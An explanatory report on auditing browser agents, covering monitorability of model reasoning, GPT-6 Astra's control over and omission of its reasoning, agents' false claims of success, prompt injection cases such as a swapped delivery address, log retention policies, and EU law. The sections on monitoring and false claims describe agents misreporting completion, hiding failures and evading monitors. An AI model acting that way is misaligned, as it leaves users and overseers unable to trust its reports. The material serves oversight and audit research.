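The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cheating runs that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of honest runs that it doesn't flag. The monitor's score is the product of the two. A monitor with a TPR of 90 percent and a TNR of 95 percent scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Guessing at random scores 0.25, and flagging every run scores 0. Because the score doesn't depend on how common cheating is, researchers can use it to compare a model that cheats often with one that rarely does.

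Influence is harder to score, because nobody can tell from a single run whether the agent would have given the same answer anyway. Suppose an agent recommends Hotel C in 20 percent of runs, and in 80 percent once a researcher adds a glowing guest review. The review must then account for at least

(0.80 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 75 percent

of the recommendations made with the review present. Guan and colleagues give the monitor full marks for detection if it attributes at least that share of them to the review. If it does so for only 45 percent, it gets 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6. False alarms lower the final score, as before.

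Monitors that received only the reasoning did much better than monitors that received only the actions and final answers, and those that received everything generally did best. Longer reasoning was also easier to monitor. OpenAI concluded that most leading models were "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". Its staff designed the tests and ran them mostly on its own models, and each test covers only one kind of behaviour.

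Monitors failed most clearly in an evaluation close to a browser agent's work. The researchers gave agents tasks they could not complete, including browsing tasks in which every tool call failed. A model then judged whether the agent hid this or falsely claimed to have finished. Monitors detected this deception much less reliably than other misbehaviour in the outcome tests, and in some runs the reasoning showed no sign of it. Guan and colleagues suggest that the agent didn't need to reason about the deception, because claiming to have finished takes no planning. Reasoning may therefore be least useful for detecting one of the simplest and most common faults in a browser agent.

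### Reasoning that graders read by accident

OpenAI later put some pressure on its models' reasoning by mistake. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many tasks and learns to repeat whatever earned a high reward, and language models often act as graders that help set the reward. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders had been able to read the reasoning of models it later released, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined the disclosure before OpenAI published it. It also notes that Anthropic had exposed the reasoning of Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in 8 percent of their training episodes.

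OpenAI argued that the accident had probably done little harm. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected part of their training. The reviewer at Redwood mostly agreed and thought this evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern the accident raised about deploying the models.

The review also describes damage that these measurements could miss. Suppose a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1 percent of the affected runs, and the grader marked those runs down. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of the runs, so this would happen in

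0.015 × 0.001 = 0.0015 percent

of them, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic.) Training runs are so large that even this might teach a model to stop mentioning the goal, while the overall scores stayed the same. The reviewer put the chance that the models had learned to suppress something of this kind at about 3 percent. Even then, a monitor would probably still catch the model planning a harmful action, because the training would have removed only the stray remarks about its goals.

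Companies can also damage a model's reasoning in less direct ways. They sometimes train a model on an older model's output, which can pass on unreliable reasoning, and training pressure on final answers can spread to the reasoning before them. A transcript's value as evidence therefore depends partly on the model's training history, which outside auditors have little access to. Even Redwood, which discussed the incident with OpenAI in detail, could not report the scale of the training because OpenAI considers it commercially sensitive.

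### Why GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is weaker evidence

In its December 2025 tests, OpenAI found that monitorability did not materially decline over two of its large training runs. Nine months later, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a "substantial decrease" for the company's new flagship model. Most of the decrease came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was shorter than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often empty or nearly empty. In tests where the two models wrote about the same amount, most of the gap disappeared.

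The gap remained in one test that is relevant to biased advice. Adding the patient's own diagnosis to a medical case shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent argument for the same conclusion. Similarly, a guest review could make an agent lean towards Hotel C while its reasoning mentioned only location and price. Astra's final answers in the medical test acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so an auditor should compare the reasoning with the answer rather than assume that the reasoning discloses more.

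The agent's choice of words matters too. In impossible programming tasks, Astra often described its workaround as normal code restructuring, while Sol was more explicit about bypassing a constraint. OpenAI says this isn't necessarily deliberate concealment. Across all the tests, monitors that saw only the actions and answers did better on Astra than on Sol, although OpenAI attributes part of that improvement to flaws in the tests. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse.

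OpenAI also measured how well models can control the form of their reasoning, for instance by avoiding certain words or using only lower-case letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed such instructions 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly, so an auditor could not learn from that reasoning how it found the answer.

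UK AISI also tested Astra and estimated that it could solve competition mathematics problems of about 31 minutes' difficulty without writing any reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the result. UK AISI also found that up to 80 percent of the reasoning summaries were missing from long simulated cybersecurity runs. Outside auditors normally depend on those summaries, so they might have no reasoning to read for much of such a run.

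In tests where OpenAI told Astra to hide what it was doing, the model sometimes evaded the company's monitors, though apparently not on tasks it could solve only by writing out its reasoning. However, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports cases where monitoring failed even though the model needed its written reasoning to reach the answer.

### What OpenAI and its critics make of this

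OpenAI is still investigating why Astra has greater control over its reasoning. The company is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on that reasoning, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture are not the cause. The control grew during reinforcement learning and is correlated with the ability to solve problems without writing anything down. If greater ability is the main cause, later models will probably be even harder to monitor.

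However, greater control does not always make a model harder to monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the instructions and monitoring tests used. Astra's score for control is a warning sign, but an auditor can't use it to estimate how much a monitor would miss in a hotel search.

OpenAI released Astra because its other tests indicated that the model was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. OpenAI also monitors both the model's actions and its reasoning live. It promised not to accept "further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that a model behaves well, and said it would share more in the coming months.

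Part of that reassurance depends on the evidence that has become weaker. In simulated coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But its reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6 percent of runs, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison without the runs in which either model had mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags. However, OpenAI found those runs by reading the reasoning, so any runs in which Astra suspected a test without writing it down are still in the comparison.

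Fortune (2026) reported that several outside safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass text through the same layers several times before producing the next word. This lets the model do more of its work without leaving any text. The experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying and extending the design until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, called on OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. This criticism is compatible with OpenAI's account, because the design could have done little harm in Astra and still do a lot in a later model that uses it more heavily.

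### False claims of success

A report can influence only what happens after the work it describes. In Agent-E, the navigator reports a summary to the planner, which uses it to choose the next subtask. The user may also act on a report, for example by travelling to York because the agent claimed to have booked a room.

A small experiment that a programmer published online in 2026 suggests that an agent's claim of success can be unreliable. Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b each attempted four simple browser tasks 20 times each, for 160 runs in total. After each run, a program checked the state of the page against a condition that the programmer had set in advance and hidden from the agent. The agents falsely reported success in 91 runs and succeeded in 64. The other five runs reached the step limit without a conclusion, and no agent ever reported that it had failed.

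Without reading the report, an auditor would put the chance that a run had succeeded at

64 / 160 = 40 percent

and after reading a claim of success, at

64 / 155 ≈ 41 percent

The experiment is too narrow to support many conclusions about browser agents in general. The programmer worked alone and found five measurement errors in the test software along the way. Both models passed the login task every time but failed two of the other tasks in 77 of 80 runs. Such consistent failure might be partly due to a mismatch between the instructions and the hidden condition. The models could report some failures honestly. When the programmer deliberately ended the login session halfway through, Mistral Small reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs.

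*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) provides stronger evidence from more capable agents. It changed the conditions browser agents worked under, then checked their claims to have finished against the results.

| Agents | Altered runs that the agent declared complete | Share of those declarations that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Four of the six text-based agents | 99–100% | 54–85% |
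| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 65% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 65% | 58% |
| Three agents that work only through the graphical interface | 38–51% | 65–94% |

The two Claude models declared completion less often than the other text-based agents, but more than half of their declarations were wrong. The tasks were difficult by design, so these percentages don't estimate how often an agent is wrong about an ordinary booking. They show that a declaration of completion can be poor evidence when something has gone wrong, which is when an auditor most needs it.

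In one of these tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item on Amazon. It submitted the return, received a forged response indicating success, and declared the task finished without checking the order's status. A person might have believed the same response, so the false report was not necessarily a lie. But checking the order's status could have exposed the error.

Agents also make false claims in other kinds of work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with the app databases in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. Among designs that explicitly signal completion, 75.8 percent of failures came with a false claim of success. False claims were more common on easier tasks, where agents declared success after very little exploration.

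The paper also found that language models acting as judges took confident closing messages as evidence of success. On AppWorld, they also favored long, complex series of actions, even when the agent had only read information and changed nothing. A company that uses a model to review finished runs could reduce the influence of closing messages by having the model assess the actions and results before it sees the agent's message.

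A report can be misleading even when most of its details are correct. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but had put the changes on a different branch from the one the user's request concerned. Among the unfaithful claims in the study, 69.3 percent overstated success. In 56 claims, an agent treated a completed step or a limited check as proof that everything worked.

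*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found 679 user reports of agents misrepresenting their own actions, 10.3 percent of the reports it analysed. People mostly write about agents when something goes wrong, so this figure doesn't measure how often the problem occurs, but the reports do show that it occurs outside laboratories. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic now scores false claims of completion in its published model assessments, and OpenAI lists overclaimed success among the misbehaviour it finds in coding work. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from the agents working under it without verifying them.

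An auditor can question the agent afterwards, but the answers are still the agent's own account. OpenAI tried follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" These helped the monitor considerably when it could read the reasoning that models wrote before answering, but less when it saw only the answers. An outside auditor who can't read that reasoning should expect little help from follow-up questions.

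### Checking the words against something else

The most direct way to check an agent's report is to look at what the run actually achieved. Before the run, someone writes down what would count as success, such as a reservation in the user's name for Friday night at no more than £120 including parking. Afterwards, ordinary software looks for that reservation, in the hotel's own records if possible, because a page that misled the agent could also mislead the check.

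The timing of the check also matters. In an earlier series of the programmer's login tests, a third model often logged in correctly, then clicked "Logout" and reported success. A check made before it logged out would have passed the run.

These checks work only for things someone thought to specify. A recommendation may also be impossible to verify this way, since no hotel's records can show that Hotel C was the best choice.

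Comparing the agent's text with its actions covers some of these gaps. Software can search the saved pages for the £89 in a note. It can also refute a claim to have compared nine hotels by counting the hotel pages the agent opened. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* tests claims this way, against tool records already in the agent's context. The comparison fails if the agent has altered the records, as METR discovered in the Hugging Face investigation, so the best records are those the agent can't access.

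Neither method can show why the agent preferred one hotel. Rerunning the step with and without a suspicious review can provide evidence that the review influenced the choice, even if the agent's reasoning never mentioned it.

The table applies these checks to the hotel search. The third and fourth texts are also invented, and the fourth comes from a later run in which the user asked the agent to book.

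| What the agent wrote | Kind of text | What could test it | What the test would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Compare: done" | Plan | The list of pages opened, which doesn't include Hotel B's | Why the agent stopped comparing |
| "Hotel A comes to £107 with parking" | Note | The saved page, with £89 and £18 | Whether the website's prices were correct |
| "Hotel A is the best choice because it is cheap" | Reasoning | Repeated reruns of the step without a suspicious review | Influences that nobody thought to test |
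| "Your room is booked" | Report | The hotel's own records | Whether another hotel would have been better |

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes from the Astra results that auditors need techniques that go beyond reading a model's reasoning. They could, for example, read the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers can record activations for labelled examples, such as true and false claims of success, and train a small classifier called a probe to tell them apart. The probe can then assess a new claim from the model's activations, even if the model wrote no reasoning.

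Auditors cannot yet rely on activation monitoring. In the Astra system card, OpenAI lists it among the alternatives it is investigating but reports no detection rates. Only whoever runs the model can record its activations, and for a hosted model that is the vendor. A probe also depends on the examples used to train it. A probe trained on deliberate lies might miss an agent that believed a forged response, because nothing in the model's activity would mark the agent's claim as false.

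## Who may keep and read these records?

The logs an auditor needs to test an agent's claims also record the user's private life in detail. The company that holds them has to decide how long to keep them, which employees can open them and how to answer an outsider who asks for a copy. European law requires some companies to keep logs but also limits how much personal data any company may hold.

### What a stolen log would contain

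Browser agents often work in accounts where the user is logged in. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* says that Claude's screenshots capture whatever is visible in the tabs it is working in and become part of the conversation. If a user asks for the date of a hospital appointment, the screenshot may also show a test result. The records may also include content that never appeared on the screen, since Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* warns that users may not be able to see all the page content that Gemini uses.

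*Big Help or Big Brother?*, a UC Davis study of AI browser assistants, found that assistants collect information from private spaces. Perplexity's assistant was an exception because its server fetched each page itself without being logged in as the user, so it received only the public version. An agent that has to change a booking in the user's account can't work this way.

A log can also expose people who have never used the agent. An inbox holds messages from colleagues, relatives and doctors who never agreed to let an AI company store what they wrote.

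Passwords are easier to keep out of a log. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a secure form that sends the user's login details straight to the remote browser. The model can't see them and ChatGPT doesn't store them. But the browser stays logged in through cookies, small files that identify the user to a website. Someone who stole a valid cookie might not need the password, so a log should leave cookies out too.

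A breach does more damage the longer a company keeps its logs. The imagined service with a million runs a day would hold records of 30 million runs if it kept each one for 30 days, and about 548 million if it kept each one for 18 months.

### What four companies keep

The table compares the main retention periods. They apply to chats and agent data in general, and special rules for agents are marked.

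| Company | Consumer accounts | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days. Up to 90 days after deletion for the discontinued ChatGPT agent, including screenshots | Until the user deletes the chat, unless an Enterprise customer sets a period of at least 90 days. Compliance logs: 30 days |
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days. Up to 2 years if safety systems flag it | Screenshots from computer use: up to 30 days by default. Enterprise customers can set their own period for chats |
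| Google | 18 months by default, or 3 months, 36 months or indefinitely. 72 hours if the user turns off Keep Activity | 18 months by default, or 3 or 36 months. 72 hours if the administrator turns off history |
| Perplexity | "As long as necessary", with sensitive Comet queries deleted after 30 days | Until someone deletes the thread, by default. Uploaded files: 7 days |

These retention periods have exceptions. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* allows longer storage for security or legal reasons, and files saved to a user's library remain after the user deletes the chat. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may keep de-identified data for up to five years if a consumer allows training. It can keep the safety scores of flagged chats for up to seven years. At Google, human reviewers read some consumer chats, and the company keeps those for up to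 three years even if the user deletes the originals.

Perplexity's retention periods are harder to establish. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' policies, quotes the "as long as necessary" wording from Perplexity's privacy policy. The 30-day figure comes from a secondary report, AlternativeTo's *Perplexity Comet introduces homepage privacy widget and local data controls* (2025). Perplexity says in its Slack app directory entry that it stores data indefinitely but can delete it on request.

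Business customers generally get more control. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity don't train their models on business data by default, and Google's staff don't review it without permission. But a business account doesn't guarantee a good audit trail. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* says the product's compliance logs included the conversation but not individual actions or the chain of thought. Perplexity's *Introduction to organization admins* says organisations with at least 50 seats can get audit logs of queries, file uploads and settings changes, but a list of queries would not show what an agent clicked.

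Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which took effect on 9 June 2026, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days. This applies to most customers who previously had an agreement that nothing would be kept, although some still qualify for an exemption. Anthropic keeps the data because some attacks are visible only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of variations of a prompt until one gets past the safeguards. If a customer uses these models through Amazon's cloud service, the data stays with Amazon, so an investigator has to request it there.

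### Collecting less, and what an auditor loses

Redaction removes sensitive details before the software stores a record. OpenAI used it for Atlas's browser memories, which were intended to personalize the browser rather than support audits. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*, the company's servers summarized pages and applied filters designed to keep out bank details, addresses and medical records. The servers deleted each page immediately after summarizing it, and the summary within seven days. If a hostile page had planted a false memory, an auditor checking after seven days would have found the memory but neither the page nor its summary.

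Crude redaction can also hide harm. In Zenity's shopping attack on Atlas, the agent replaced the victim's delivery address with the attacker's. If a filter replaced both addresses with "[ADDRESS]", the log would show no change. Numbered labels such as "[ADDRESS 1]" and "[ADDRESS 2]" would let a reviewer see that the address had changed without learning either one, but nobody could use the redacted record to rerun the step from its exact input.

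A company can avoid recording the most sensitive moments. ChatGPT agent took no screenshots while the user controlled its browser, for example to type a password. This leaves a gap in the record, so an auditor couldn't tell from screenshots whether the user or the agent had left a harmful setting on the page.

Another option is to store the log on the user's device. Digital Watch's *Comet browser update puts privacy in users’ hands* reports that Comet keeps passwords and payment details there, and Atlas could summarize pages on some Macs without sending their content to OpenAI. If full logs were stored this way, a breach of the company's servers wouldn't expose them. But the company couldn't search across its users for others who had encountered the same malicious hotel review. The user could also lose the log, or edit it before a dispute. If the company held the latest hash from the log's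 chain, it could detect an edit without reading the contents.

Deleting most records quickly and keeping flagged runs longer limits the number of records at risk. Anthropic does this, keeping flagged chats for two years. However, its safety systems check for violations of its usage policy, so they may not flag a run in which the user was the victim. A user's complaint should therefore also trigger longer retention.

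Access controls leave the record intact but restrict who can open it. For business data retained under its June policy, Anthropic allows only a small group of approved reviewers to read conversations, for example after an automated system flags one. It logs each access, and the reviewers can't alter the log. OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT agent let authorised staff and contractors view content to investigate abuse, provide support, handle legal matters or, unless the user opted out, improve its models. OpenAI also logs their access. These controls mainly slow an internal audit, but the company still chooses the auditors.

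Summaries need the same restrictions, because a line such as "the user asked about side effects of an HIV drug" reveals as much as the page it came from. Anthropic restricts its monitoring summaries as tightly as the originals, and according to Sumers and colleagues, only its Safeguards team uses the system that produces them.

Anthropic's Clio is designed to let staff study how people use Claude without reading individual conversations. A model extracts features such as topic from each conversation, and the software groups similar conversations. A model is then told to describe each group without private details, and Clio discards groups with too few users. Staff might learn, for example, that many people ask for help comparing hotels, but not what any one of them asked.

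This protection removes the cases that many audits need. If 100 hotel searches out of ten million encountered the same injected instruction, Clio would probably place them among ordinary hotel searches, or discard them if they formed a separate group. Clio could help a company discover that complaints about one booking site were increasing, but not what happened to a particular customer.

### What the AI Act requires

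Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, follow its performance after it goes on the market, and monitor it in use. Except for remote biometric identification, the article doesn't list what each entry must contain, and it doesn't require a copy of every page the system reads.

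Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A stream of permission requests that people approve out of habit would be a poor way to meet this duty.

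Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same rule for deployers, meaning organisations or professionals that use the system. It also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

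Most browser agents fall outside these four articles, since booking a hotel is not a high-risk use and a person who uses an agent privately is not a deployer. But Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, includes systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, such as those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. Berschadski suggests that recruiters could have a Chrome agent scan profiles on professional networking sites and create files on candidates.

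Article 6 exempts some systems on that list, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but not if they profile people. An agent that copied candidates' names into a spreadsheet might therefore be exempt, while one that ranked them probably wouldn't be. The classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, as described in its instructions and marketing. Under Article 25, an employer that turns a general-purpose agent into a high-risk recruitment tool can take on the provider's duties.

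None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, had entered into force and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

Some current retention periods would then be too short for a high-risk use. OpenAI keeps compliance logs for 30 days and tells Enterprise customers to download them if they need them longer. An employer using a recruiting agent would have to download the logs and check that they recorded the agent's actions. Google lets administrators delete chats after three months, which would also be too soon if the chats were the employer's only log.

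### What the GDPR forbids

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to all of these products when they process the personal data of people in the EU. A company must have a specific purpose and a legal basis for processing this data. It may collect only what it needs for that purpose and keep the data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires, though the GDPR doesn't set a fixed number of days.

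Possible future use is a weak reason to keep records under the GDPR. A company has a better argument if it names a risk, such as fraud or prompt injection, and explains why it needs 30 days of pages to detect it. Google cites "legitimate interests", one of the GDPR's legal bases, both for its security work and for processing data about a named contact when a user asks Gemini to summarize an email from that person. Health data has stricter rules, and an email about a colleague's illness is a difficult case because the colleague has not consented.

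The two laws conflict less than they seem to, because the AI Act requires a record of events, while the GDPR mainly limits the personal data attached to those events. For a recruiting agent, a company could keep the time, the action, the result of any check and a hash of each page for six months. It could delete the pages themselves after 30 days unless someone had flagged the run or complained. But an auditor who arrived in the fourth month could then establish only that the agent had opened a candidate's profile, not what it had read there.

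People can also ask a company to erase their data, although the GDPR makes exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims. Erasing the content and keeping its hash preserves the log's chain, but a bare hash doesn't always hide what it came from. A British mobile number consists of 07 and nine more digits, so there are at most

10^9 = 1,000,000,000

possibilities. A modern computer can hash all of them in seconds and find the one that matches. The software can prevent this by adding a long random value to each piece of content before hashing it, and deleting that value together with the content.

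### Who outside the company may look

Investigators want original records because a company's selection or summary can leave out important information. For instance, OpenAI's first set of transcripts from the Hugging Face attack left out most of the relevant activity, and METR could tell only because it had a separate record for comparison.

Missing records can also lead people to blame the wrong person. United Nations University's *Perplexity Comet* argues that Comet acts through the user's own login and leaves no audit trail, so auditors will attribute its actions to the user. If an agent followed a malicious instruction to send an email, the employee using it might then be unable to show that they hadn't sent it themselves.

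The companies' privacy argument is strongest against requests for large numbers of records. When The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, a US court ordered the company to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally removes deleted consumer chats within 30 days, according to its *Response to NYT data demands*. Most of the people affected had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The argument is much weaker when a user asks for the record of their own run, though even that record may contain other people's emails.

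Another objection to giving outsiders copies of the records is security. Thieves could steal any of those copies, and a log that shows which attacks a monitor missed would help the next attacker. The companies also want to keep their models' reasoning from competitors, but that concern doesn't apply to the web pages, the user's request or the list of clicks, and these three are enough to explain many failures.

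Having auditors inspect the records on the company's premises, as in METR's investigation, answers much of the question of who may keep and read them, although OpenAI kept some control over what METR could examine and publish. A stronger arrangement would let the auditor draw a random sample of runs, check it against another record, and state publicly how much the company had removed.

Certification cannot replace this kind of access. Google has outside auditors check Gemini against security standards such as ISO 27001, but as of October 2026 those checks do not cover Gemini in Chrome. Such certificates also concern how a company protects data, so they would not show why an agent booked a particular hotel.

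The law gives outsiders limited access to these records. Under Article 21 of the AI Act, a national authority can demand a high-risk system's logs from its provider. Independent researchers have no equivalent right under the Act, so they need the company's agreement. Under the GDPR, individuals can request a copy of their own personal data, but the company may withhold parts that would harm other people's rights. It could also try to cite trade secrets to withhold the model's reasoning.

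### A booking the user says she never approved

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a hotel in York and adds, "Don't book anything yet." Forty days later, she finds a non-refundable charge of £107 from Hotel A on her card statement. She tells her bank that she never approved it. At least four explanations are possible, and checking each one requires a different record.

| What may have happened | Record that would support it | Who probably has it |
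|---|---|---|
| She approved the booking and forgot | The confirmation request as she saw it, with her answer | The agent's vendor, and the user if it is in her chat history |
| The agent paid without asking | The click on the payment button, with no request before it | The agent's vendor |
| A guest review told the agent to book | The page as the model received it | The agent's vendor, if it has not deleted the page |
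| Someone else used her account | Times and locations of logins | The vendor and the hotel site |

The records left on day 40 depend on the product. With Chrome's auto browse, she could probably still find the chat in her Gemini activity and the hotel's web address in her browser history, where an icon marks the sites the agent visited. Google stores the page content only temporarily and doesn't include it in her Gemini activity, so she couldn't check it for a malicious review herself.

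OpenAI's cloud browser is designed to ask for confirmation in the chat before a payment, so a user who still has the chat can check whether the request is there. If the user deletes the chat, OpenAI normally erases it within 30 days. Claude in Chrome saves its sessions, including screenshots, to the user's history. But if an independent developer built the agent on Claude's computer-use feature, Anthropic by default deletes the screenshots within 30 days, and after that only the developer could still have copies.

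Google warns in *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* that the agent may complete a purchase without permission, and it holds the user responsible for unexpected results, including purchases. Anthropic also holds users responsible for purchases Claude makes for them.

Those terms don't settle what the bank owes her. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, when a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank has to prove that the payment was properly authenticated. The bank's record that someone used her card details is not necessarily enough to prove that she authorised the payment. The regulations don't mention browser agents. The bank could argue that she authorised the payment by giving the agent access to her card. She could reply that she had told the agent not to book, so her original request is as important as the payment record.

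A user who may need a chat as evidence should save it at once and ask the vendor for her data. The UK's version of the GDPR normally gives the vendor a month to reply, and a vendor that deletes chats after 30 days could erase the evidence in that time. She can also ask the vendor to preserve data she needs for a legal claim, even if the vendor no longer needs it. Anthropic's policy already allows it to keep consumer chats to resolve disputes.

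The bank needs to see only part of the run, and the rest might include the user's emails or a visit to a medical site. If the log's chain covers a hash of each entry, she can hand over the original request, the confirmation step and the payment page in full, and only the hashes of everything else. The bank can then check the chain against a final hash that an outsider has held since the booking, and confirm that nobody has changed those three entries. But someone on her side has to read the complete log first, because a vendor that chose the entries could leave out the guest review that caused the booking.
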